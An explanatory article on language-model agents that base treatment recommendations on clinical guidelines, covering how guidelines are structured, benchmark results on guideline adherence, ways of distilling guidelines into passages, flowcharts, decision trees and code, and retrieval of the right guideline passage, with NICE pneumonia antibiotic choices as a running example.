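# Treatment recommendations from language-model agents that must rest on clinical guidelines

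## Clinical guidelines and why agents are made to rely on them

A guideline-grounded treatment agent is a medical AI system that takes its treatment recommendations from a clinical guideline and shows the clinician which passage they come from. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads the patient's case and writes the answer, but the medical content should come from the guideline rather than the model's training data. For example, the planning component of AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, searches only for clinical guidelines and cites the ones it finds, according to *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026). Developers accept this restriction because a language model can write a convincing treatment plan that is out of date, follows another country's practice, or can't be traced to a source.

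### What a guideline contains

A clinical practice guideline is a document in which a professional or public body recommends how to care for patients with a given condition. *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), an Institute of Medicine committee report requested by the US Congress, defines the term more narrowly. It requires a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. A systematic review uses an explicit method to search for all the relevant studies and appraise them. This definition excludes consensus statements and plain expert advice, which can look much like guidelines. Specialty societies, government agencies, disease advocacy groups, health insurers and companies all write guidelines. By 2011, one international database listed more than 3,700 of them from 39 countries. Their quality varies considerably. The report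 cites a study of bulletins from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists in which only 29 percent of recommendations had good and consistent scientific evidence behind them.

The individual recommendation is the part of a guideline that matters for an agent. The Institute of Medicine committee wanted each one to state exactly what to do and in what circumstances, with separate ratings for the strength of the advice and confidence in the evidence. For example, the July 2025 guideline of the American Thoracic Society, a US society of lung specialists, covers community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside hospital). It suggests three or four days of antibiotics, rather than five or more, for adult outpatients who have become clinically stable. The society rates the recommendation as conditional and the evidence as low-quality.

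Exceptions are harder to see because they often appear elsewhere in the document. The US recommendation on influenza vaccination includes its exception in the same sentence: everyone aged six months or older should have the vaccine each year unless they have a contraindication, meaning a medical reason against it. The pneumonia recommendation includes no exception, and patients in hospital fall under separate recommendations. NICE, the body that writes national guidelines for England, excludes COVID-19 pneumonia and ventilator-associated pneumonia from its own pneumonia guideline in a general scope statement. A program that extracts one sentence from such a document can easily miss the exception.

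Many panels produce the two ratings with a system called GRADE. The wording of a recommendation shows its strength. In the *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering*, "clinicians should" marks a strong recommendation, where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, and "clinicians can consider" marks a conditional one, where the balance is close and the right choice may depend on what the patient values. An agent that turns "consider" into "give" has changed the recommendation, even if the drug and dose are right. The evidence grade runs from high to very low and shows how much the panel trusts the estimated effect of the treatment, but it does not determine the strength of the recommendation. The *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies* state that a panel may recommend something strongly on weak evidence if, for instance, the benefit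 is clear and the risk minimal. In the same pneumonia guideline, the American Thoracic Society strongly recommends against steroids for hospital patients whose pneumonia is not severe, although the evidence is low-quality.

An institutional protocol, or standard operating procedure, is a hospital's own approved set of rules for treatment. It is narrower and more concrete than a national guideline. If an adult with pneumonia cannot take oral medicines, NICE asks clinicians to "consider" sending them to hospital or seeking specialist advice, and to explore local options for intravenous antibiotics. A hospital protocol settles such questions, and can name the antibiotic, the dose and route, the substitute for patients with a penicillin allergy, and the time limit for the first dose. Those choices depend on the hospital's drug list and the bacteria common in its area, so a protocol that is right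 for one hospital can be wrong for another. Many protocols also circulate only inside the institution, so they are unlikely to appear in a language model's training data.

### Agents, retrieval and the model's own knowledge

A language model learns from a very large body of writing to produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. The model's own knowledge of medicine is what it retains from this training. Researchers call it parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's numerical parameters. It has no dates and no reliable record of which document a statement came from.

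A language-model agent is a model set up to work in steps. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (Zhi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 300 papers, contrasts it with a plain model, which reacts to each message as it arrives. The agent it describes plans, keeps a running memory of the patient and calls outside tools, such as a guideline search or the patient's records, before it answers.

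One such tool is retrieval, in which a program searches a document store and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common arrangement, in which software divides the source texts into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetches the chunks closest in meaning to the question. Retrieval gives the model text that its operators can update, but it does not eliminate hallucination, which is output that the model's inputs and sources do not support. The model still writes the answer itself, and it can misread a passage or add to it.

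### What can be wrong with a fluent plan

Clinical guidelines change and sometimes reverse. According to Pharmacy Times, the 2019 guideline from the American Thoracic Society and the Infectious Diseases Society of America suggested not routinely giving steroids for severe community-acquired pneumonia. The American Thoracic Society's 2025 guideline recommends them. Human authors can miss such changes too. *Corticosteroids in severe community-acquired pneumonia* (2025), a letter to the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, pointed out that a review in the journal's October issue had still relied on the 2019 text. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the European Association of Urology advised doctors in 2024 to consider sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer, then removed the advice in 2025 after the drug lost its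 US approval for that disease.

Models differ in how often they give outdated answers. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions in which one option matched the current guideline and another matched the version it had replaced. GPT-5 chose the superseded option in 15 percent of answers and the small Llama-3.2-3B in 27 percent. Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, but it did not collapse for those that appeared after a model's training ended. The researchers suspect that recent guidance appears less often in training text than older, much-cited guidance.

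Geography causes a similar error. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested seven of Google's Gemini models on 731 pairs of cases where the US and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians, give different advice. Without any guideline text in the prompt, the models scored on average 11.1 percentage points higher on the US version of a case than on the international one. Some of the wrong answers used British terms, such as 999 for the ambulance, while applying American criteria for diagnosis or treatment, so a reader in London would have had little reason to check them further.

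A reference list would help if the sources reliably supported the answer, but they often don't. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models. Between 50 and 90 percent of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Web search reduced the problem, but about 30 percent of individual statements from GPT-4o with search were still unsupported.

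### CPGBench: recognising a guideline and following it

CPGBench measures how models use clinical guidelines without being given the text. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, collected 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025 by nine countries and regions and two international organisations. They used GPT-4o to extract 32,155 recommendations, each with its context, action, goal and strength. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a conversation for each recommendation in which a doctor applies it with a patient.

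The researchers used the conversations for two tests. In the detection test, the model read the whole conversation, and had to identify any clinical recommendation in it and name the guideline behind it. In the adherence test, the conversation stopped just before the doctor's recommendation, and the model had to write the doctor's next turn without further instructions. GPT-4o then judged whether the answer contained the original recommendation. The eight models tested came out between April 2024 and August 2025. Baichuan-M2 and HuatuoGPT-o1 are medical models, and the other six are general models.

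| Model | Recognised the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

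Every model recognised far more recommendations than it followed, and the best adherence score (63.2 percent) was lower than the worst recognition score (71.1 percent). The researchers singled out 6,632 recommendations where an omission or a mistake could cause severe harm or death within hours to days. All eight models recognised a larger share of these than of the full set, but followed a smaller share. GPT-5 recognised 87 percent of them and followed 61 percent.

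Part of this gap comes from the design of the tests. The detection test shows the model the recommendation, whereas the adherence test requires the model to produce it unprompted in a single turn. A model that used that turn to ask the patient a sensible question would score zero, so the adherence figures do not estimate how often a model gives dangerous advice. The judge also made errors, once accepting a passing mention of "immunotherapy" as adherence to a recommendation for one particular drug, tebentafusp. On clear-cut answers, though, its adherence scores agreed well with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). These limitations do not as easily explain the results in the middle column of the table. Even GPT-5 could name the right guideline, which a clinician needs in order to check a plan, less than a third of the time.

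Newer models probably follow guidelines better. The Google study uses different cases and a different scale. With no guideline in the prompt, the share of plans in line with the reference rose from 71.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 83.1 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and fewer than 1 percent of plans contained a major deviation. As models improve, grounding is needed less to fill gaps in general medical knowledge and more to provide the current edition, the local rule and a source that a clinician can open, which better training does not supply.

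### Three demands, asked for or enforced

To count as guideline-grounded, an agent must take the treatment content of its answer from a supplied source and show that source to the clinician. If no supplied source covers the case, the agent must say so and not add treatment content from elsewhere.

A developer can write each requirement into the prompt or build it into the software around the model. An instruction in the prompt makes the model more likely to comply but can't guarantee it, because the instruction is just more text for the model to process. Software outside the model can guarantee some things, since it runs the same way whatever the model writes.

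An agent can be asked to meet the first demand with an instruction such as "answer only from the guideline below". *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow this kind of instruction. Each of 16 models received a guideline, a patient case that could be resolved from the guideline text alone, and the instruction to follow the guideline step by step. Across 7,458 cases, the models reached the correct final decision 58 to 76 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 63 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 75 percent. When the models had to gather the facts by questioning a simulated patient, the best result was 45 percent. GPT-5.2 generated the cases and the reference answers, so a few of these errors may be defensible readings of the guideline. However, a check of the material from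 500 guidelines found faults in fewer than 1 percent of the cases, far too few to explain the shortfall.

To make an agent rely on guidelines, a developer can let the model choose only the number of a stored recommendation and have an ordinary program print the text. The model can still pick the wrong recommendation, but it cannot alter the dose. Zhi and colleagues describe a stricter family of systems that confine the agent to a fixed workflow or decision tree and use the language model as the conversational front end. These systems are less flexible, since a tree has no branch for a patient its designers did not foresee.

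The second demand can also be handled either by instructing the model or by having a program check its output. A model told to cite its source will usually cite something, but the findings of Wu and colleagues show that such a citation can have little value. A program can instead compare the quoted words with the stored guideline and withhold the answer if they do not match.

Models are inconsistent in meeting the third demand when they are only asked to. Guan and colleagues offered "I don't know" as an option in their test. GPT-4o chose it in 37 percent of answers, GPT-5 in 2.5 percent and GPT-4.1 never, although GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 each picked a superseded recommendation at least 15 percent of the time. A program can enforce the demand by stopping and referring the case to a clinician if the search returns no recommendation for the condition, which takes part of the decision away from the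 model.

Enforcement can only partly verify that a citation is sound. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about any citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A program can answer the first with certainty. Matching the quoted words helps with the second, provided the agent adds no claims of its own around the quotation. For the third, the model or the clinician who reads its answer must judge, for example, whether a patient's pneumonia counts as severe or whether an exception three pages later applies. Even a correctly matched guideline gives a general professional standard, which may not be the best treatment for the individual.

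## Turning a guideline into text or rules an agent can use

Guideline distillation means condensing a guideline into shorter text, a flowchart or executable rules that an agent can use. (In machine learning, "distillation" usually has an unrelated meaning, which is training a small model on a larger one's output.) Developers have tried four main forms. With short passages and plain-text flowcharts, the language model must work out what applies to the patient. With a decision tree, software gives the model one question at a time. With executable code, the model supplies only the patient's facts, and an ordinary program derives the recommendation. Decision trees and code leave less reasoning to the model during treatment, but someone has to interpret more of the guideline beforehand, and a mistake in that interpretation affects every patient the rule covers.

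### What makes a guideline PDF difficult

Guidelines mix prose with tables, flow diagrams and references to other sections or other guidelines. *Using Clinical Guidelines, domain ontology, and LLMs for Personalized Leukemia Treatment Recommendations* (Xu, Dumontier and Sun) notes that converting all this to plain text can destroy the decision logic, because some of that logic is in the layout.

Conditions can also sit many pages away from the actions they govern. Suppose an adult with community-acquired pneumonia and a penicillin allergy sees a family doctor in England. In NICE's *Pneumonia* (2025), guideline NG250, the recommendation on choosing an antibiotic (1.6.2) names no antibiotic. It sends the reader to a table that runs over three pages, and the other conditions are elsewhere:

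| What the agent needs | Page of the PDF |
|---|---|
| How to judge severity: clinical judgement plus the CRB65 score | 8–9 |
| Suspected sepsis: use a different guideline | 16 |
| Local resistance, recent antibiotics, earlier test results | 16–17 |
| When to continue beyond five days | 17 |
| Drugs and doses for low-severity disease with penicillin allergy | 19 |
| Kidney or liver impairment, pregnancy, breastfeeding: consult the BNF, the British drug formulary | 20 |
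| Which macrolide to prefer in pregnancy | 24 |

CRB65 gives one point each for confusion, fast breathing, low blood pressure and being 65 or older. Macrolides are antibiotics such as clarithromycin and erythromycin. A program that copies only page 19 will have the correct drugs and doses but will lack nearly all the restrictions on their use.

The table's layout is also ambiguous. For severe pneumonia it lists co-amoxiclav, then the word "With", then clarithromycin, then "Or", then erythromycin for pregnant patients. This means co-amoxiclav plus one of the two macrolides, but a program could read it as "co-amoxiclav with clarithromycin, or else erythromycin" and recommend erythromycin alone for a pregnant woman with severe pneumonia. NICE's *Community-acquired pneumonia (adults presenting to primary care)*, a three-page visual summary of the same guideline, avoids the ambiguity by writing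 "PLUS ONE of the following 2 options".

Small notes in a guideline matter too. For severe pneumonia with a penicillin allergy, the PDF recommends levofloxacin and mentions advice not to combine that class of drug with a corticosteroid. The American Thoracic Society recommends corticosteroids for severe pneumonia, so a patient could easily be given both. A web version of the same row from NICE warns of lasting side effects but does not mention corticosteroids, so the contents of a distilled rule can depend on which official copy the developer started from.

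### Recommendation-sized passages

The simplest approach is to cut the document into passages that each hold one or a few complete recommendations. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) split 841 US guideline documents into 3,127 chunks, from which GPT-5.4 extracted 4,750 candidate recommendations. For each one, it recorded the patient group, the condition, the action, any exceptions and, where available, the evidence grade. Automated checks then removed 827 candidates that did not pair a condition with a concrete action and 127 near-duplicates, leaving 3,796. The pipeline took at most eight recommendations from each document, which was enough to generate training data but would leave out most of a guideline the size of NICE's.

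As a passage, the advice for the allergic patient could read:

> For adults with low-severity community-acquired pneumonia who have a penicillin allergy, or for whom amoxicillin is unsuitable, give one of the following: doxycycline, 200 mg on day 1 and 100 mg daily on days 2 to 5; clarithromycin, 500 mg twice daily for 5 days; or, in pregnancy, erythromycin, 500 mg four times daily for 5 days. If sepsis is suspected, use the sepsis guideline instead. Source: NG250, recommendations 1.5.3 and 1.6.2, pages 16 and 19.

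This form stays close to the original wording and includes a page reference that a clinician can check. It also keeps the "or" in the first sentence, which extends the advice to patients without an allergy. It includes the sepsis exception only because somebody added it from three pages earlier. The passage still leaves out the severity criteria, the BNF checks and the note on macrolides in pregnancy, and the model has to determine whether the advice applies to the patient.

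Giving models guideline passages alone has brought modest gains. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 synthetic patients with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well its answers followed the guideline, it scored 0.475 without the guideline and 0.549 with retrieved text. Shen and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the three best-matching guideline excerpts for each question, and average accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose from 53.3 to 54.1 percent. Those benchmarks mostly test diagnosis, and the researchers cut each excerpt to 700 characters, which could remove an exception at the end. The models that Chen and colleagues tested often made errors even when given the correct guideline, so finding the right passage is only part of the difficulty.

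### Flowcharts written as text

A text flowchart states the order in which to check the conditions. The treatment agent HemaGuide, for example, works from flowchart files. The pneumonia advice becomes a branch like this:

```
Sepsis suspected?
  yes -> stop here and use the sepsis guideline
  no  -> Severity (clinical judgement with CRB65)?
    moderate or high -> go to those branches
    low -> Penicillin allergy, or amoxicillin unsuitable?
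      no  -> amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day, 5 days
      yes -> Pregnant?
        yes -> erythromycin 500 mg four times a day, 5 days
        no  -> ONE OF
               doxycycline 200 mg, then 100 mg daily, 5 days in all
               clarithromycin 500 mg twice a day, 5 days
```

The sepsis exception now comes first, where the model is unlikely to overlook it, and the alternatives are explicit. But the branch also adds a decision that is not in the table. NICE lists erythromycin as the option for pregnancy next to the other two drugs, and defers to the BNF on whether those suit a pregnant patient. Its note on page 24 prefers erythromycin "if a macrolide is needed" and mentions weighing benefits against harms. The flowchart reduces this to a yes or no. That choice may well be sensible, but an agent that quotes the flowchart is giving the developer's interpretation rather than NICE's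 own recommendation.

Copying the table literally would be no safer. Its note on pregnancy names erythromycin as the preferred drug and applies to the whole table, but the row for moderate disease with a penicillin allergy lists only doxycycline and clarithromycin. An agent that followed that row would not offer erythromycin to a pregnant patient.

Models can draft these charts. Xu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to turn a leukaemia guideline from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US alliance of cancer centres, into structured text that preserved its tables and diagrams. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then converted the text into three graphs, one for each subtype of the disease. The nodes are decisions and treatments, and the links between them are labelled with conditions. The researchers checked the graphs by hand and corrected diagrams that the model had misread.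 GPT-4's guideline adherence rose to 0.631 with the structured text and step-by-step instructions, and to 0.662 with the graph.

These results probably overstate how well the graph works. The researchers generated the 20 patients from paths through the same graphs, so every patient fitted a branch exactly. The adherence score also counts expected terms, such as "transplantation", and does not check whether the whole plan is right. Because the structured text came with reasoning instructions, the test can't show how much the format contributed.

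Even an official summary can stop matching its guideline. NICE's visual summary, last updated in October 2025, cites guideline NG51 for patients with suspected sepsis, but the current PDF of the full guideline links to NG253 and two companion guidelines. The summary is also labelled as covering only part of the guideline. A file distilled from a guideline therefore needs its own version date, and someone has to compare it with the original whenever either changes.

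### Decision trees that the model walks through

A model that reads a whole flowchart can skip a step without anyone noticing. A program can prevent this by storing the flowchart as a tree and asking the model about one condition at a time. Researchers had already tried structured versions of guidelines for COVID-19 and hepatitis C in 2024, mostly with models that are now several generations old. Xu and colleagues reported that models including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 matched the correct treatment more often when they followed a tree than when they answered directly.

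*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process by using a language model to convert guideline text or a picture of a care pathway into a list of nodes in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Each node has a name, an action to take if the answer is yes, and the next node to visit if the answer is no. Some nodes also list criteria and the minimum number the patient must meet, such as two of three features for migraine without aura. For long guidelines, the system builds a small tree for each segment, then joins the trees.

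To assess a patient, the software starts at the first node and prompts the model with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient has a thunderclap headache (a severe headache that peaks within seconds). If a node has several criteria, the software prompts the model about each one separately and counts how many are met. It logs every question and answer so a clinician can find the step where an assessment went wrong. The software controls the path and the final action, but each answer still depends on the model's judgement.

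The researchers had to check every tree by hand because the model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a node required or lumped related assessments together. It also handled time limits less reliably than symptoms. A wrong count has the same effect as a wrong AND or OR. For example, a node may require low severity, penicillin allergy and pregnancy before recommending erythromycin. If the model writes "at least two" instead of all three, a pregnant woman with mild pneumonia and no allergy would also get the drug.

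Deng and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on 323 synthetic patient notes about headache, lower back pain and suspected prostate cancer. It identified every patient who needed a referral. However, a program that referred everybody would have scored almost as well on the back-pain and prostate notes, because all 99 back-pain patients and 91 of the 96 prostate patients needed a referral. The headache notes are more informative because they include 30 patients who did not need one. The reported precision of 0.82 implies that the system referred about 21 of those 30.

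Choosing the exact action was harder. On this task the F1 score, which combines missed and wrongly chosen actions and is 1 when there are neither, was 0.77 for prostate cancer, 0.72 for back pain and 0.44 for headache (0.47 in the paper's abstract). Prostate decisions rest largely on laboratory values, which leave little room for interpretation. The headache notes contained phrases such as "denies neurological deficits", and the model often treated a denied symptom as a reason to refer. The back-pain guideline depends on how long the pain has lasted and whether it has improved, and the model sometimes put patients on the wrong branch. On average, the system also stopped earlier than it should have. The trees put urgent conditions first and a "yes" triggers an action at once, so one mistaken "yes" near the top prevents the system from reaching the right node.

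These scores measure how well GPT-4o follows a tree, not whether the tree matches the guideline, because another model wrote the test notes from the trees. Using an unchecked tree can be worse than using none. When Shen and colleagues adapted the method so that Qwen3.5-9B drew a new tree for each question, the model's average accuracy on their benchmarks fell from 53.3 to 40.2 percent.

### Rules that run as code

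In the fourth form, the model extracts facts from the patient's record and a program applies the rule. For the allergic patient, a short Python function could look like this:

```python
def low_severity_penicillin_allergy(p):
    needed = ["adult", "sepsis_suspected", "severity",
              "penicillin_allergy", "pregnant"]
    if any(p.get(fact) is None for fact in needed):
        return "ASK: a required fact is missing"
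    if p["sepsis_suspected"]:
        return "USE THE SEPSIS GUIDELINE"
    if not (p["adult"] and p["severity"] == "low"
            and p["penicillin_allergy"]):
        return "THIS RULE DOES NOT APPLY"
    if p["pregnant"]:
        return "erythromycin 500 mg four times a day, 5 days"
    return ("ONE OF: doxycycline 200 mg, then 100 mg daily, 5 days in all; "
            "clarithromycin 500 mg twice a day, 5 days")
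```

The model cannot change a dose in this function, and the function will not run if the patient's pregnancy status is missing from the record. However, it omits patients for whom amoxicillin is unsuitable for reasons other than allergy. It also doesn't account for local resistance, recent antibiotics, kidney function or whether the patient can swallow tablets. It takes severity as a single word that someone else must supply, although NICE asks for clinical judgement. If a developer deleted the two lines about sepsis, the function would still run without an error message.

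Shen and colleagues produced thousands of such functions. GPT-5.4 turned each of the 3,796 extracted recommendations into a decision tree with conditions such as "age 65 or over". It then checked whether the tree was complete, whether every branch led to an output and whether the source supported every variable. This left 2,800 trees, which a conventional program translated into Python without a language model. Of the resulting functions, 2,793 passed tests of whether they ran properly and matched their trees.

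Those last tests compare the code with the tree, so they can't detect a tree that misrepresents the guideline. Only GPT-5.4 checked for that, and it was reviewing the kind of work it produces itself. When the researchers looked closely at one rule, on collecting urine from children with a suspected kidney infection, they found a mishandled exception. The guideline calls for a catheter if a reliable clean-catch sample is unavailable, but the function, which had passed every automated check, could recommend both methods at once. Nobody has measured how common such errors are in the other functions.

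*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) describes NICE-2-ASP, a system that turns guidelines into rules in answer set programming. In this language, the programmer writes logical rules and a program called a solver works out what follows from them. For example, `offer("pancreatic protocol CT") :- have("obstructive jaundice")` means that a patient with obstructive jaundice should be offered that scan. Claude Opus 4.5 first listed the medical terms in a guideline, then defined the relations between them, such as "have" and "offer", and finally wrote the rules, which clinicians checked. A reviewer can correct a mistake at any stage before it affects the next.

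The system produced 40 rules from guidance on pancreatic cancer and 56 from guidance on lung cancer. Three clinicians compared each rule with the sentence it came from. They judged most of the pancreatic rules correct, but only 54.8 percent of the lung rules. The lung result is the fairer test because the six worked examples in the prompt came from the pancreatic guidance. When the model wrote the rules in one step instead, 58.2 percent of the lung rules were correct, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

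The model's most common error was to leave something out of an otherwise plausible rule, such as the word "urgent". It also failed to represent the order of events in an instruction to scan the patient before draining the bile duct. It rarely invented content, and did so only once in the pancreatic rules, when it replaced an ordinary CT scan with the "pancreatic protocol CT" that appeared in nearby sentences. The researchers made a similar slip in one of the examples they wrote for the prompt, which turns "aged 60 and over" into "older than 60" and so excludes patients who are exactly 60.

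Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists. An average of 89 percent of the program's recommendations were correct, and it made 77 percent of those it should have made. Seven of the 18 misses came from one rule, which should have applied to seven patients but was applied to none. The researchers attribute most of the errors to the model's reading of the patient descriptions, not to the rules.

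Missing information is especially risky in answer set programming, which treats any unrecorded fact as false. If a record does not mention a penicillin allergy, a rule that requires "no penicillin allergy" will apply, and the program may recommend amoxicillin to a patient nobody has asked about allergies. Hospital records are often incomplete, so the software has to distinguish "no" from "unknown", as the Python function's first check does.

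*GuideSkill* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses code for diagnosis instead of treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compiled the diagnostic criteria for each disease into a function that rates the patient's findings on four levels, from "not supported" to "confirmed". For each new case, a language model proposes five possible diagnoses and extracts the findings that each function needs. The software then averages each diagnosis's function score with a score for its place in the model's ranking, which is 1 for first, one half for second and one third for third. With this method, GPT-5.4 averaged 54.6 percent accuracy on four diagnostic benchmarks, compared with 48.3 percent when given retrieved guideline text.

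This design lets the guideline influence the answer without controlling it. Under the averaging formula, the model's second choice can overtake its first only if the guideline function scores the second higher than the first by more than half of the scale. The guidelines covered the correct diagnosis in 56.5 percent of the test cases. A second version of the system fills the gaps with rules that a model derived from past cases. This raises coverage to 99.5 percent and accuracy with GPT-5.4 to 57.0 percent, but the added rules are not based on guideline passages, so a treatment agent built this way would have no passage to cite for answers that rely on them.

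### Rules outside the model or in its weights

Shen and colleagues used their functions to create training questions and did not intend them to run during patient care. A program filled in invented patient details and ran the function to obtain the correct action, and GPT-5.4 wrote out the reasoning. In about half of the roughly 10,000 questions, one finding changes and the model has to work out the new action. Training Qwen3.5-9B on this material produced MedGuideX and raised average accuracy on the four benchmarks from 53.3 to 58.9 percent, whereas training the same model on the raw guideline text lowered accuracy to 48.5 percent.

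The researchers also tested whether the model could distinguish a single finding that changes the recommended action from one that doesn't. They had GPT-6.1 Sol write 100 patient cases from guidelines not used in training, along with two edited versions of each case, for 300 cases in total. Each edited version differed from the original in one finding, and only one of the two edits changed the recommended action. Every model received the relevant guideline passage and all the facts it needed. A third model, labelled "direct training" here, was trained on the same questions, but with answers that GPT-5.4 wrote from the guideline text without running the functions.

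| Model | Original case | Edit keeps the action | Edit changes the action | All 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 66% | 61% | 49% | 58.7% |
| Direct training | 72% | 67% | 54% | 64.3% |
| MedGuideX | 74% | 70% | 61% | 68.3% |

MedGuideX gained most where the action had to change, which is where repeating the usual answer is most dangerous, but it got both the original and the changed case right in only 51 of 100 pairs, compared with 35 for the untrained model. Direct training also produced more than half of the overall improvement, and the remaining difference is 12 cases. No clinician reviewed the answer key, which GPT-6.1 Sol supplied, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Judge models accepted the written reasoning in about 60 percent of MedGuideX's answers, so some of its correct actions had a missing or faulty justification.

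*Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026) presents GUIDER, another way to train a model to reason from guidelines. Clinicians can reach the same treatment through different valid steps, so GUIDER is designed not to penalize a model for departing from a single path through a tree. During training, the model writes out a series of decisions and a final answer, and receives the reward R = A + λAP. A is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, P measures how closely the written steps resemble several plausible paths, and λ sets how much the steps count. A wrong answer therefore gets no reward, however closely the steps match a plausible path.

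On MedGUIDE, a benchmark built from cancer guidelines, GUIDER reached a weighted accuracy of 82.5 and a guideline adherence score of 73.5, each about three points above the best competing method. However, the measure P is crude because it compares the sets of words in two paths and discards words of one or two characters, such as "no" and "65". Two paths that disagree about whether a patient has a symptom, or about an age limit, can therefore receive the same score as identical paths.

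GUIDER needs no guideline when it answers. This is a drawback for an agent that must show its source, although GUIDER's developers present it as an advantage. Training builds the rules into the model itself, so an answer cannot be traced to a stored passage, and a changed recommendation requires new training. With external rules, a developer can correct one entry and keep the old version on file. External rules do not necessarily reduce accuracy either. In diagnostic tests by Cao and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B with the full function library outperformed every retrained version they compared it with, although that library included the rules derived from cases.

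The two approaches can work together. In the single-edit test, MedGuideX had the guideline passage in its prompt and applied it more reliably than the untrained model did. An agent could use a model trained this way to read the patient's facts and interpret the text, and still take the drug and dose from a stored rule that a clinician has checked.

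## Finding the right guideline and placing it in the prompt

To use a library of guideline passages, flowcharts or rules, an agent must find the ones that apply to the patient. It usually selects a document first, such as NICE's pneumonia guideline, and then a passage in it, such as the table row on low-severity pneumonia with a penicillin allergy. Software then places the selected text in the model's prompt. This is called guideline injection and is unrelated to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system for querying NICE guidelines. Its prompt template has one slot for the user's question and another for the retrieved passages. Other agents skip passage selection and inject a whole document or flowchart.

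### Selecting the document

Finding the right document is fairly easy once someone has made a diagnosis. Bergamaschi and colleagues gave Gemini models a catalogue of 354 titles from the US edition of *BMJ Best Practice* and let them choose up to five for each patient. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right title in 97.3 percent of treatment cases and 88.8 percent of cases about which tests to order, but in only 56.1 percent of cases about what could be causing the symptoms. Shortness of breath could fall under dozens of titles, while known atrial fibrillation falls under one. A wrong diagnosis will therefore lead a treatment agent to the wrong guideline.

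Adding more documents does not solve this. Raising the limit from five titles to nine increased the average number the model chose from 3.84 to 6.22. With limits above three, the model found the right document more often, but the extra documents brought in competing recommendations that largely cancelled the benefit.

Some developers give document selection to a separate agent. Oncology News' *Tumour board–inspired AI system improves interpretation of oncology guidelines* describes a system built by Jiasheng Wang and colleagues in which a coordinator agent picks the guideline, several others extract information from its text, tables and figures, and a review agent writes the answer. On 100 oncology questions, the system chose the correct guideline 94 times and answered correctly 90 times, which was better than several standalone language models. It therefore answered at least four questions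 incorrectly despite having chosen the correct guideline.

### Searching for a passage

Most systems search for passages by comparing embeddings, the vectors (lists of numbers) that an embedding model produces for the question and for each passage. The cosine similarity between a question vector q and a passage vector d is q·d / (|q||d|), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The passages with the highest scores go into the prompt. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to two German guidelines, one on narrowing of the carotid artery in the neck and one on acute stroke. The researchers split the guidelines into 770 chunks of up to 1,024 characters and gave the model the five highest-scoring chunks for each question.

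BM25, an older method, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Vach and colleagues compared it with four embedding models on 384 questions, each written by a language model from one chunk. BM25 returned that chunk among its top five results for 82.0 percent of the questions. The best embedding model did so for 78.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, and the worst for 34.1 percent. The test probably favours BM25, since a question written from a chunk tends to reuse its words, while a doctor's notes may describe the same problem in different terms.

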